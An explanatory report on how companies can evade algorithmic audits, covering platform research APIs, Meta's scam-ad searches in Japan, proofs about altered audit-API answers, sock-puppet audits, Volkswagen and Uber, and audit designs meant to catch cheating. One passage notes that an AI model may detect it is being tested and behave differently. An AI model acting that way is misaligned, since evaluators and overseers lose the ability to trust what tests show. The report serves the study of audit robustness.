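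Rules and deletions, rather than a broken API, explain most of these figures. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from Instagram accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. In November 2025, Meta lowered the threshold for viewing posts to 100 followers, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the same posts. The 50% figure is therefore out of date for what researchers can view, but it remains a fair guide to what they can download, because downloads still exclude posts from unverified Instagram accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers.

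On TikTok, deletion could account for most of the gap. When the researchers checked in early March 2025, 23% of the posts had disappeared from the platform or become private. Withholding such posts is reasonable, since people who delete a video usually want it gone. But only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the missing posts had been played more than a million times. A researcher who used the API a few weeks after the election would have missed political posts that voters had seen.

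The tools also left out information about the posts they did return. For a single Instagram post, Meta sent 236 data fields to an ordinary user's browser and 100 to a researcher using the API. Some of the missing fields appear from their names to record warnings, fact-checks or limits on sharing, which researchers need to see whether a platform intervened. Their exact meaning is uncertain because Meta does not document them. The count exaggerates the loss, because many of the fields are probably of no use to anyone outside the company.

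In 2025, Bernhard Rieder, Adrian Padilla and Oscar Coromina found a different weakness in YouTube's search API by running the same eleven queries every week for six months. The results changed from week to week, and the number of videos that a search could find from a given period dropped sharply 20 to 60 days after publication. The search function may simply favour recent videos, which would suit most viewers, and again the evidence shows no plan to mislead. But the API is a poor research tool, because a study of last year's election can miss much of what people posted, and another team may be unable to reproduce it.

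### Meta and the Japanese regulators' searches

The Japanese case is different because there is direct evidence of what the company wanted. In 2024, scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, some with AI-generated celebrity endorsements, were angering Japanese regulators. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, according to Jeff Horwitz's Reuters investigation, which is available in full on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

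Meta's staff cleaned up Ad Library search results because they realised that the regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company was dealing with scams. The documents describe the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A governing-party member of parliament told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, although Reuters does not show that the cleaner search results were the reason.

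Meta then built lists of keywords for other countries, meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid past scams. Whenever a search brought up an ad, Meta's systems now checked that ad again for violations. These checks probably caught some real fraud, but they also meant that searching the library for scams could remove the evidence of them, while similar ads that nobody had searched for did not get the extra check.

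Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it "disingenuous" to suggest the deletions were misleading and argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

Stone's argument about the library would hold if Meta had been removing scams without regard to who might search for them. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta's staff delete those 500, the regulators see the number of scams fall to zero, though the true number has fallen by only 5%. The decline in user reports is better evidence for Meta, since those reports don't depend on keyword searches, but that figure also comes from the company. The European Commission's preliminary finding against Meta in December 2026 supports the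 opposite conclusion. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports that scam ads had received billions of views in the EU.

In this example, the library contains no false data. The deleted ads are gone from Facebook too, so comparing the library with Facebook would show no discrepancy. By contrast, TikTok's view counts were wrong for individual videos, and checking the website exposed the errors. In Japan, the records could be accurate while the conclusion drawn from them was wrong, because Meta had worked out which searches the regulators would run. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the result "regulatory theater".

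The documents are strong evidence that Meta intended to influence what regulators found, but they do not show that it invented results or kept scam ads running without listing them in the library.

### How the faults came to light

Outsiders found most of these faults by comparing the data with another source. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, notes that without a second source, the output of an audit API raised no suspicion. The paper cites TikTok's discrepancies during the European elections as an example of detected manipulation. This overstates the evidence, because the audits found wrong numbers but did not establish why they were wrong. Comparisons can show that two sources disagree, but the evidence of what Meta's staff were trying to do in Japan came from internal documents.

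Giglietto caught Facebook's error using another Facebook publication, so the other source did not have to be independent of the company. Presumably, nobody at Facebook had checked the two against each other. A company that meant to deceive researchers would be more careful. Website scraping, donated data and sock puppets are harder for a company to control, but platforms' terms often forbid automated collection, and Facebook had already used its terms to stop two such projects in 2021.

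Some studies have nothing to check the API's data against. AI Forensics could count the missing TikTok videos because it started with a list of videos that people had received. A researcher who asks the API for every video with a certain hashtag has no such list, and *TikTok's Research API* warns that without scraping there is no real way to know whether the results are accurate.

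## Can an auditor tell from the answers alone that they were altered?

An auditor who tests a hiring model through an audit API usually has nothing to check the answers against. If the company can recognise the auditor's queries, and the auditor knows nothing else about how the model behaves, the auditor can't tell from the answers alone that the company altered them. Computer scientists have proved this for models that answer yes or no, and worked out how many answers a company would need to change.

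### Two measures of unequal treatment

Both of the usual measures compare acceptance rates, the share of each group's applicants that the model accepts. The demographic parity gap, used in the hiring audit above, is one group's rate minus the other's. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other's. If a model accepts 50% of men and 12% of women, the gap is 38 percentage points and the ratio is 12/50, or 0.24. Equal rates would give a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1.

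An auditor can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether they compare two rates by their gap or their ratio. Rates of 10% and 5% pass a ten-point limit on the gap, but their ratio is only 0.5. Rates of 95% and 80% fail that limit with a gap of 15 points, although their ratio is 0.84.

Auditors who use the ratio often require at least 0.8. This "80% rule" comes from American guidelines on employee selection published in 1978, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission now plans to rescind. According to the National Law Review, the Commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not affect the proofs below, which work for any threshold.

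Neither measure accounts for whether the model accepted the right people. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes the gap as the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because a company can improve it by accepting more women, whether or not they are qualified. Other measures compare acceptance rates only among qualified applicants, but then the auditor has to know who was qualified.

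### Why one source is not enough

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider a company that runs one model for its customers and can run a different one on its audit API. The auditor chooses the applications and sees only the answers. The company knows which applications the auditor sent and which measure the auditor will calculate.

If the model's true answers meet the standard, the company sends them. If they don't, it looks for another set of answers to the same applications that does. If no such set exists, every company would fail the audit, however fair its model, and the audit would be useless. If one does exist, the company sends it and passes. An honest company with a fair model could have sent exactly the same answers, so no calculation on the answers can tell the two companies apart.

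A company might cheat by retraining its model, adjusting borderline decisions, overwriting answers by hand or using some other method. Whichever it uses, the only change in the answers the auditor receives is that some rejections become acceptances, or the reverse.

A careless company might still arouse suspicion, for example by accepting a woman with no relevant experience and rejecting one with twenty years of it. But the auditor would find this odd only because of a belief, formed independently of the answers, about how a sensible hiring model behaves. Without such beliefs, the auditor would have to accept that any set of answers could have come from an honest model, as long as the company always gave the same answer to the same application.

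The result is nearly obvious, since an auditor who sees only the company's answers can judge only those answers. It is still useful because it rules out a purely statistical remedy. It applies mainly to audits that a company passes, because a company has little reason to make itself look worse. A failed audit is therefore better evidence than a passed one, although an honest error can make a company look worse than it is, as happened with Facebook's missing users.

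### A worked example

Suppose again that a hiring model accepts 50% of men and 12% of women, and that the standard requires the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's. To pass the audit, the company has to raise the women's rate to 40%. If the auditor sends applications from 1,000 women, the model accepts 120 and rejects 880. The company changes 280 of the 880 rejections, about 32%, to acceptances. It doesn't change the men's answers or the answers its customers receive.

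Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found the same percentage in a simulation. They trained a simple model on Adult, a standard dataset of American census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The ratio of women's to men's positive predictions was 0.24. The simulated company passed the audit once it had changed about 32% of the women's negative answers.

The company would still fail the audit if it changed fewer answers. In the hiring example, changing 10% of the women's rejections would raise the ratio only to 0.42, and changing 20% would raise it to 0.59. The auditor would reach the correct verdict in both cases without knowing that the company had lied.

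Auditors normally deal with uncertainty by sending more queries. The table shows what happens if this auditor sends more, with equal numbers of men and women.

| Women in the audit | Rejections changed | Ratio in the audit | Approximate 95% range | Ratio for real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 280 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 2,800 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.24 |

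A larger sample gives the auditor a more precise estimate of how the audit API behaves, but no information about how the model treats real applicants. A stricter auditor might require the estimate's whole range to lie above 0.8, but the company could meet that standard too by changing more answers.

### How many answers must the company change?

Suppose instead that the standard were a gap of at most ten points. The true gap is 38 points, so the company has to hide 28. By the rule given earlier, it must change at least as many answers as the gap it has to hide times the size of the smaller group. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, this is again 280 changes. Godinot and colleagues prove the rule from the fact that each changed answer affects only one group's acceptance rate, and moves it by one divided by the size of that group. A change in the smaller group therefore has the largest possible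 effect, and dividing the amount to be hidden by that effect gives the minimum number of changes. A company can usually hide the gap with this minimum if it makes all its changes in the smaller group.

The first hiring audit, where changing two of 400 answers hid an excess of one point, makes cheating look more powerful than it is. With 200 people in each group, chance alone can move the measured gap by up to about ten points in either direction, so even with unaltered answers an auditor couldn't reliably tell a gap of 11 points from one of 10. Hiding a large disparity takes many more changes. In a balanced set of 400, the company with the 38-point gap would have to change 56 answers, or 14% of the total.

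Disparities in real data are often small enough to need few changes. Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a company would have to change to hide half of its gap on several public datasets:

- On records of credit card customers, the gap between men and women was 2.8 points, and hiding half of it took 38 changes among 6,750 answers.
- On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the gap by race was 16.4 points, and the company needed 39 changes among 1,389 answers.
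- On a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, the gap by language was 0.8 points. Seven changes among 18,225 answers were enough, partly because the smaller group made up only about 8% of the data.

### Do better-chosen queries help?

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examined whether an auditor can do better by choosing queries cleverly, for example by using each answer to decide what to ask next. Their rules favour the auditor. The company must answer truthfully during the audit. It may switch to another model afterwards, but the new model must repeat every answer the auditor already has, because the auditor could send the same queries again. The auditor also knows what type of model the company uses.

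They prove that clever selection gains nothing if the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. With such a model, the answer for one applicant gives no information about the next. Once the audit is over, the company could accept every man and reject every woman whom the auditor hadn't asked about, or do the reverse. The distance between the gaps in these two extreme cases is:

**2 − (share of men audited) − (share of women audited)**

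The gap can run from −1, when the model accepts only women, to +1, when it accepts only men, so the largest possible distance is 2. If the auditor has checked 10% of each group, the distance is still 1.8. It doesn't matter which 10% the auditor checked (the theorem is titled "No need to aim"), so a random sample is as good as any other.

Real models can't produce every possible pattern, so the 2024 study also tested four common types of model on three datasets. It used 500 settings and audits covering 10% of the data. More flexible models generally left the company more room to change its behaviour after the audit, and the most flexible came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the datasets. Simple linear models left very little room on the two larger datasets.

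Choosing the settings that were hardest to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%, so a company could evade an audit with little loss of accuracy. But the settings with the best accuracy were mostly easy to audit, so a company that simply wanted a good model would tend to end up with one that an auditor could check, at least for data of this kind.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how large a gap a company could open after passing an audit of a given size. Suppose the population is 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the approved model accepts half of each. To favour men as much as possible, the company would accept the 500 men it had rejected and reject the 500 women it had accepted. Each query can block at most one of those 1,000 changes. If an auditor made 400 queries and every one blocked a change, the remaining 600 changes would be enough for a gap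 of 60 percentage points. If the 400 were a representative sample, only about half would block a change, and the gap could reach 80 points.

More queries help here, unlike in the example with the altered audit API, because the company can't change the answers it has already given. But even if the auditor chose its queries perfectly, it would have to check half the population to remove the risk completely. With real models, the harm was again much smaller than in the worst case. When Verma and colleagues tested a simple model on COMPAS, about 50 queries left the company little room to change its behaviour.

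These more hopeful results hold only if the company must produce its answers with a model of a known type. Godinot and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the company can overwrite selected answers without retraining anything. A company that does this on its audit API can return whatever answers it likes, even with the simplest linear model.

### If the company cannot recognise the queries

A company can recognise queries on an audit API without effort, because only auditors use it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* even assumes that the company receives all the queries before it answers any. The paper presents this as the worst case, since auditors usually send queries one at a time.

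A company that sees every query in advance can change as few answers as possible, but it could also pass the audit without seeing them first. In the hiring example, it could accept every third woman the model rejected. The women's acceptance rate would rise to about 41% and the ratio to 0.83, which is enough to pass.

If the company can't tell the auditor's applications from everyone else's, it has to alter its answers to real customers in the same way. It then really does accept about 41% of women, so the audit's result is true. The next section covers whether companies can detect undercover auditors.

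*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* assumes that the company's answers are honest, at least when hospitals, employers or campaign groups each test a language model with cases from their own files. However, some of the auditors may be dishonest. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, adding two who worked for the company and reported invented counts moved the measured gap from 23 points into the range that counted as fair.

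### If the auditor knows something else

The proof also fails if the auditor knows how the model treated some real applicants. Suppose the auditor has the true answers for five randomly chosen applications and mixes those applications in with the rest. In the example with 280 changes among 2,000 answers, the chance that the company altered at least one of the five is about 53%. With two changes among 400 answers, the chance is only about 2.5%, so a few known answers will usually miss a small deception.

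Comparing the answers with what the auditor already knows works only if the company doesn't know what the auditor knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proves that a company with that information can choose answers that are both fair and consistent with the auditor's expectations, as long as such answers exist. For example, if the auditor checks the model against a public dataset, the company can answer those cases correctly and alter its answers to others. Similarly, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that if the auditor relies on the company to say how many mismatches between two sources are normal, the company can name a figure high enough to cover its own changes.

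Sometimes the company also chooses the cases. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that selects which records to give the auditor so that its model looks fair. Every record can be genuine, so an auditor who sees only the sample can't tell that the selection is biased. A supervisory authority with access to the full dataset can test whether the sample resembles it.

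A larger sample helps the authority because it makes a biased selection harder to pass off as chance. Suppose the model accepts 37.5% of women in the full dataset but 40% in the company's sample, just enough to raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.8. With 100 women in the sample, that 2.5-point difference could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would be about five times the standard error, and the authority would have good reason to suspect the company of choosing the records. This comparison is reliable only if the full dataset, which the company also keeps, is genuine.

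## What do undercover audits add, and can companies detect them?

An undercover auditor reaches a system through the same accounts, apps and websites as the public. If the company can't identify the auditor, it can improve the audit's results only by changing what everyone gets. Undercover audits can therefore provide a second source of data when an audit API can't be trusted. But companies detect some of them. TikTok's bot defences cut short a study of its recommendations in the 2024 US election, and Volkswagen and Uber used software that treated official inspections differently from ordinary use.

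### From housing tests to sock puppets

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed undercover audits, called audit studies, in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014). Some audit studies send trained testers to apply in person for the same job or mortgage. Others, called correspondence tests, use written applications. For example, researchers send employers fictitious CVs with equal qualifications but different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha", and compare the replies.

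In-person tests are harder to interpret because two testers never differ only in race. A tester who expects discrimination may also behave in a way that provokes it. Sandvig and colleagues proposed using computer programs as testers on internet platforms, which they called a sock-puppet audit. Programs have no expectations, and the researcher decides exactly how two of them differ. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to housing in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, building online profiles associated with particular demographic groups.

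Early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, so no single landlord had much reason to fight the result. An audit of YouTube or TikTok concerns one company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected such audits to face "organized and powerful corporate opposition".

All these tests depend on deception. Researchers don't ask for consent, because the people being tested must not know about the test, and they waste the time of people who have done nothing wrong. Urman et al. (2024) write that scholars accept this partly because there is often no other way to document discrimination, and that courts have found classic audit studies legal. This tolerance has limits. In 2001 a Columbia University professor sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to study their customer service, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

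Sandvig and colleagues thought the legal risk of fake accounts would make sock puppets unworkable in many important cases, and preferred to pay real people to carry out the tests. Many researchers have used sock puppets anyway, because a program can run far more tests than a person can.

### How a sock-puppet audit works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether watching a video for longer makes TikTok recommend more like it. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tested this and several other influences in January and February 2025. They worked roughly as follows:

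1. They created new accounts in pairs, with one account in each pair as the control.
2. They gave the other account a different history. Depending on the test, it watched videos on chosen topics for longer, liked them or followed their creators.
3. They ran both accounts at the same time and, except when testing the effect of location, in the same country. The videos available on TikTok change constantly, so accounts that run on different days may differ for that reason alone.
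4. They also ran pairs that behaved identically, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance.
5. They repeated each test over four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart, so that TikTok had time to respond. They ran some tests again with fresh accounts and got similar results.
6. They compared the difference within each pair with the difference that chance would produce.

Suppose 70% of the videos differ between two accounts that behave identically, and 80% differ when one account lingers on football videos. The lingering then explains only about 10 percentage points of the difference. An auditor who hadn't compared two identical accounts might have attributed the full 80% to the lingering.

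*How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) recommends such baselines and advises auditors to control for anything, such as age, that could affect both a user's behaviour and the recommendations.

The auditor also has to check that the invented history has worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 accounts built to look like politically minded users aged 22 to 25. In a pilot, accounts watched partisan videos passively, but TikTok's recommendations did not become meaningfully political. The researchers switched to a method that included active searching, and checked each account's recommendations before going further. Without that check, they might have found no difference between left-wing and right-wing accounts simply because TikTok was treating both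 as apolitical.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

The most detailed recent example is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which examined whether TikTok's "For You" feed treated the two main parties alike. The feed chooses almost everything a user sees, so users have less choice over what they see than on YouTube or Facebook.

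Every week from late April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new TikTok accounts. It used nine to watch Democratic videos and nine to watch Republican ones, divided equally among New York, Texas and Georgia. The other three, in Georgia, had no political history. On the partisan accounts, the team spent a day playing up to 400 videos it had chosen, then six days playing whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models classified the recommended videos from their transcripts, and the team checked this method against human judgements.

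Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. Much of that material attacked Democrats instead of praising Republicans. In *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team reports that Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic content 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican content 5.8% of the time.

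The 2025 preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* tests whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. It uses 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if likes, comments, shares or follower counts had driven its choices, and none produced a skew as large as the real one. TikTok could also be using a measure of engagement that outsiders can't see. For this to explain the skew, the preprint calculates, the parties' videos would have to differ on that measure by 98 times as much as they differed in likes.

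Popularity therefore looks like a poor explanation for the skew, but the test was not perfectly balanced. The Republican channels used to train the accounts more often belonged to independent creators, while the Democratic ones more often belonged to officeholders. Only about 23% of the recommended videos had transcripts, although the team found a similar partisan mix in a sample of videos without them. The researchers say they can't tell whether TikTok designed the skew or it emerged from how the system responds to users.

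The same team had found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's American recommendations in 2023, so its methods don't seem to always produce a Republican skew. The team could not have answered the question with any research API, because an API provides posts and their statistics but doesn't show what the algorithm would choose for a particular user.

### Lost accounts and short-lived results

The team attempted 567 week-long runs and could use only 323. TikTok's bot detection closed some accounts, and internet failures ended other runs, including several weeks of runs in Texas. They had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but had to stop because TikTok strengthened its bot detection after 11 November.

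There is no sign that TikTok was trying to stop research. Platforms need to remove fake accounts, which can distort elections. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, for example, researchers found thousands of bot-like accounts promoting the candidate Călin Georgescu. An auditor's sock puppet can look much like these accounts to an automated filter, even though it only watches.

Losing accounts can also skew the comparison, because the remaining accounts may no longer be alike if a filter catches more from one side. Ibrahim and colleagues matched accounts of opposite leanings from the same state and week, and compared the same number of recommendations from each. This corrected for some accounts having watched fewer videos, but it could not fill in the weeks without data.

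An auditor will find it harder to notice a platform ignoring an account's activity than closing the account. After their experiment, Mosnar and colleagues requested their bots' records under European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The records suggested that in some tests TikTok's recommendation system might not have counted the bots' likes and follows.

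A filter that discounts suspected bots could explain this. But the follow button on TikTok's website didn't seem to work for ordinary accounts either, so a technical fault could explain at least part of it. This means an auditor can wrongly conclude that following a creator has no effect, but it isn't evidence that TikTok shows auditors a cleaner feed.

Undercover audits are expensive too. Some platforms require a phone number for each account, which can add significant costs, according to *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025). As a result, samples can be small. The 25 accounts in the study of TikTok comments yielded about 60 recommended videos each, or roughly 1,500 in total.

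Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits of TikTok, partly because the site had changed so much that they had to rewrite the software. In a 2022 study by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman, following a creator influenced recommendations the most, whereas by 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the difference could also come from the method, since the team found that choosing another measure of similarity could reverse a conclusion. A single undercover audit is therefore weak evidence about how a platform behaves a few years later.

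### Checking sock puppets against real users

Sock puppets don't behave much like people. The standard bot in the 2025 experiment watched each video to the end, for up to two minutes. Mosnar and colleagues cite records from real TikTok users showing that people leave most videos before the end. Harpenau and colleagues expect bots to imitate people less well when an audit depends on more than the first few interactions. The election accounts were all about a week old, so they reveal little about someone who has used TikTok for years.

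Data donation avoids this problem because it records how real users behave. Volunteers can install a browser add-on, as in the AlgorithmWatch project, or request their own data from the company and pass it on. But volunteers may not resemble other users, and causes are hard to establish. If young men see more violent videos than older women, the platform may be responding to their age, sex or past viewing, or to something the researcher never recorded.

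Donated data is not always independent of the company either. An add-on records what appears on the screen, but the company prepares the file that a user requests. A dishonest company could leave things out of that file, but it would have to do so for users in general because it can't know in advance who will donate.

Researchers can reduce some of these weaknesses by combining bots with data from real users. Vombatkere and colleagues compared bots with donated records and estimated that TikTok personalised only 30% to 50% of the videos it recommended. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users after their audit. Republicans were more likely to report seeing content that favoured their side, and Democrats did not report the equivalent, which fits what the audit's accounts received. The survey gives the audit only modest support, because people's memories of their feeds are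 unreliable.

Sock puppets have no opinions, so they can't show whether a feed changes anyone's mind. A 2026 experiment on X used real people for this reason. As the communication researcher Timothy Graham describes, Germain Gauthier's team randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed. The algorithmic group's political opinions moved in a more conservative direction than the chronological group's. X lets every user switch between the two feeds, so this kind of experiment doesn't need special access.

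Another 2026 study, led by Ziv Epstein, found that X's algorithm prioritizes engagement. Stanford University (2026) explains that the algorithm gives particular weight to replies and treats engagement as a sign of what people want. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that self-identified Democrats received more "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. The reason is unclear. The study covers a different platform and uses a different measure, so it doesn't confirm the TikTok result, but it makes an engagement-based explanation harder to dismiss than the 48 models suggest. A feed that rewards angry replies could show people attacks on their own side without anyone at the company intending it.

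| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | How the company could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Can isolate one cause | Short, artificial histories | Ban the accounts or treat them differently |
| Data donation | Records what real people saw | Unrepresentative volunteers, and causes that are hard to separate | Block the add-on or omit data from users' files |
| Experiment with real users | Can measure effects on people | Needs many willing participants | Change the feed during the experiment |

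### Volkswagen and Uber

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to pass a laboratory test before they could be sold in the United States. Each car ran on rollers through a fixed, published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

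In spring 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured their emissions on public roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the work and published the report in May 2014. The two Volkswagens' emissions were roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit, although both cars had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too.

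The road tests had shown that the laboratory results were misleading, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after American regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Uber tried to detect undercover checks by identifying the officials who carried them out. When it entered cities where its service might be illegal, some officials posed as customers and ordered rides to catch drivers. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to avoid them. Staff identified accounts that probably belonged to officials, using signs such as frequent use of the app near government offices. The app could then show those users fake cars or no cars at all.

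Uber said the tool protected drivers from people who might attack them and blocked users who broke its terms of service. Those purposes are legitimate, but Uber also used the tool against inspectors. Within days of the report, it promised to stop doing so. When inspectors in Portland, Oregon, tried to order rides in 2014, drivers canceled, which can happen to any customer. The public learned the reason only because current and former employees talked to the newspaper.

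An undercover audit must hide the auditor's name and also keep the company from recognising the audit by the account's behaviour or the questions it asks. Volkswagen could recognise a test without knowing who was running it, because the test always followed the same pattern. Meta's staff in Japan could predict which searches regulators would run, so they didn't need to identify individual regulators.

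### How much detection is too much?

A company can pass an undercover audit by detecting only some of the queries. Suppose the hiring model from the earlier sections has a true gap of 20 percentage points between the acceptance rates of men and women, and the limit is 10. The auditor now sends the applications through ordinary customer accounts. If the company recognises a random 60% of them and accepts men and women in that group at the same rate, the measured gap falls to about 8 points and the model passes.

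Under these assumptions, the share the company has to recognise is:

**1 − (permitted gap ÷ true gap)**

The company would need to recognise half the applications if the true gap were 20 points, but only about 9% if it were 11 points. It could recognise fewer if it favoured women in those applications.

Wrongly flagging ordinary users also does less harm to a company deceiving auditors than to an honest one blocking bots. Suppose a platform has a million users and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them. If the company banned them, it would lose about 10,000 real customers. If it gave them the compliant version of the system instead, they would probably never notice. A company that wants to mislead auditors can therefore use a much less accurate filter than a company that closes the accounts it flags.

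Auditors could ask a platform to exempt their accounts from its bot defences. This would prevent accidental bans, but the company would then know which accounts to watch. An exemption would be safer if a third party held the list of accounts, but the bot defences would still have to let those accounts through without revealing them to the platform's staff.

### Unannounced tests of AI models

Publicly sold AI models are in some ways easier to test undercover than social networks. An auditor can buy API access as an ordinary customer and send the same CV under two names hundreds of times, as in a traditional correspondence test, without first spending a week building a fake viewing history. Chatbots that remember past conversations are harder to test this way, but API requests don't usually include earlier exchanges unless the customer adds them.

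The auditor also tests the product that customers get, including its filters. If the developer provides a separate channel for evaluators, the auditor can send the same questions through both channels and compare the answers.

A paid account is not anonymous, because the developer has the customer's payment details and an API key that links every request to that customer. Some developers also ask for proof of identity. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before they could use some of its advanced models through the API.

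Developers also monitor requests for misuse, which affects some audits much more than others. Questions about CVs or medical advice look like ordinary use, but an auditor testing whether a model will help write malware has to send the kind of request that monitoring is designed to catch. The developer may then block the account before the test is complete. Like TikTok's bot defences, this monitoring can stop auditors even when it isn't aimed at them. Developers can also recognise well-known test questions, whoever sends them, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

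Some models are not on public sale. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and those organisations disclosed. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

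The restriction had a good safety reason, since an anonymous account would have given criminals the same access as auditors. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An undercover test of Fable 5 could show how well those safeguards worked for an ordinary customer, but not what the stronger model would have answered to the requests that never reached it.

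Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Outsiders can't buy access to these models, and there are no customers who could donate records of the models' answers. An external auditor can test them only if the developer provides access.

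## How can an audit be designed to expose altered answers?

To catch a company altering its answers, an auditor needs to know something the company doesn't. The auditor might already have correct answers to some of the questions, have seen how the system treats ordinary users, or hide which answers it will read. It can also ask to see the model's inner workings, which are harder to falsify than a yes-or-no answer. Researchers have tested all four designs, mostly in simulations, and none of them catches all cheating. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* points out that research on these defences generally assumes the auditor is honest.

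### Labelled cases the company has not seen

Suppose the hiring auditor has independent recruiters mark all 400 applications "invite" or "reject" before the company receives them. The auditor can then compare men's and women's invitation rates, as usual, and also count how often the API's answers differ from the recruiters'. Some answers will differ even if the company hasn't altered any, so the auditor sets a limit in advance and suspects manipulation only if the count exceeds it.

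*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proposes this method and works out when it succeeds. To hide a gap between two groups, a company has to overwrite some of its model's answers. If the model is accurate, many of those answers were right, and overwriting them makes the API look less accurate, so the company will change as few as it can. Existing methods for repairing biased models solve the same problem, since they try to close the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy. A company can apply one of these methods to the auditor's cases and leave its real model unchanged.

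The earlier company with the 38-point gap has to change 56 of the 200 women's answers to meet a ten-point limit. Suppose its unaltered model disagrees with the recruiters on 60 of the 400 applications, and the auditor allows up to 80 disagreements. If the recruiters also rejected those 56 women, the total rises to 116 and the auditor catches the company. If the recruiters invited half of them, the changes add 28 disagreements and remove 28, so the total stays at 60 and the company passes both tests.

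The check therefore works least well when the discrimination is least justified. If a model wrongly rejects qualified women, the company's false answers are more accurate than its real ones, so comparing them with the recruiters' marks makes the company look better. In the paper's theory, the chance of detection depends on how far the auditor's labels are from the nearest set of answers with no gap, relative to how much disagreement the auditor allows. When that distance equals the allowed disagreement, detection is certain. When the labels show no gap, the auditor has no chance of catching a company that changes as few answers as possible.

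The researchers also tested the method on two real datasets. Models used Minnesota census records to predict whether a person had a job, and photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether the person was smiling. Without a limit on disagreement, the simulated company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, usually all of its model's gap. The researchers then set a limit and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases. When the model predicted smiling, the gap that the company could hide shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three tests, the company could still hide part of its gap from an auditor with thousands of cases.

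Smiling is easy to recognise, so competent models make few mistakes and the auditor can allow very little disagreement. Hiring is probably closer to the harder cases, since recruiters often disagree about the same application.

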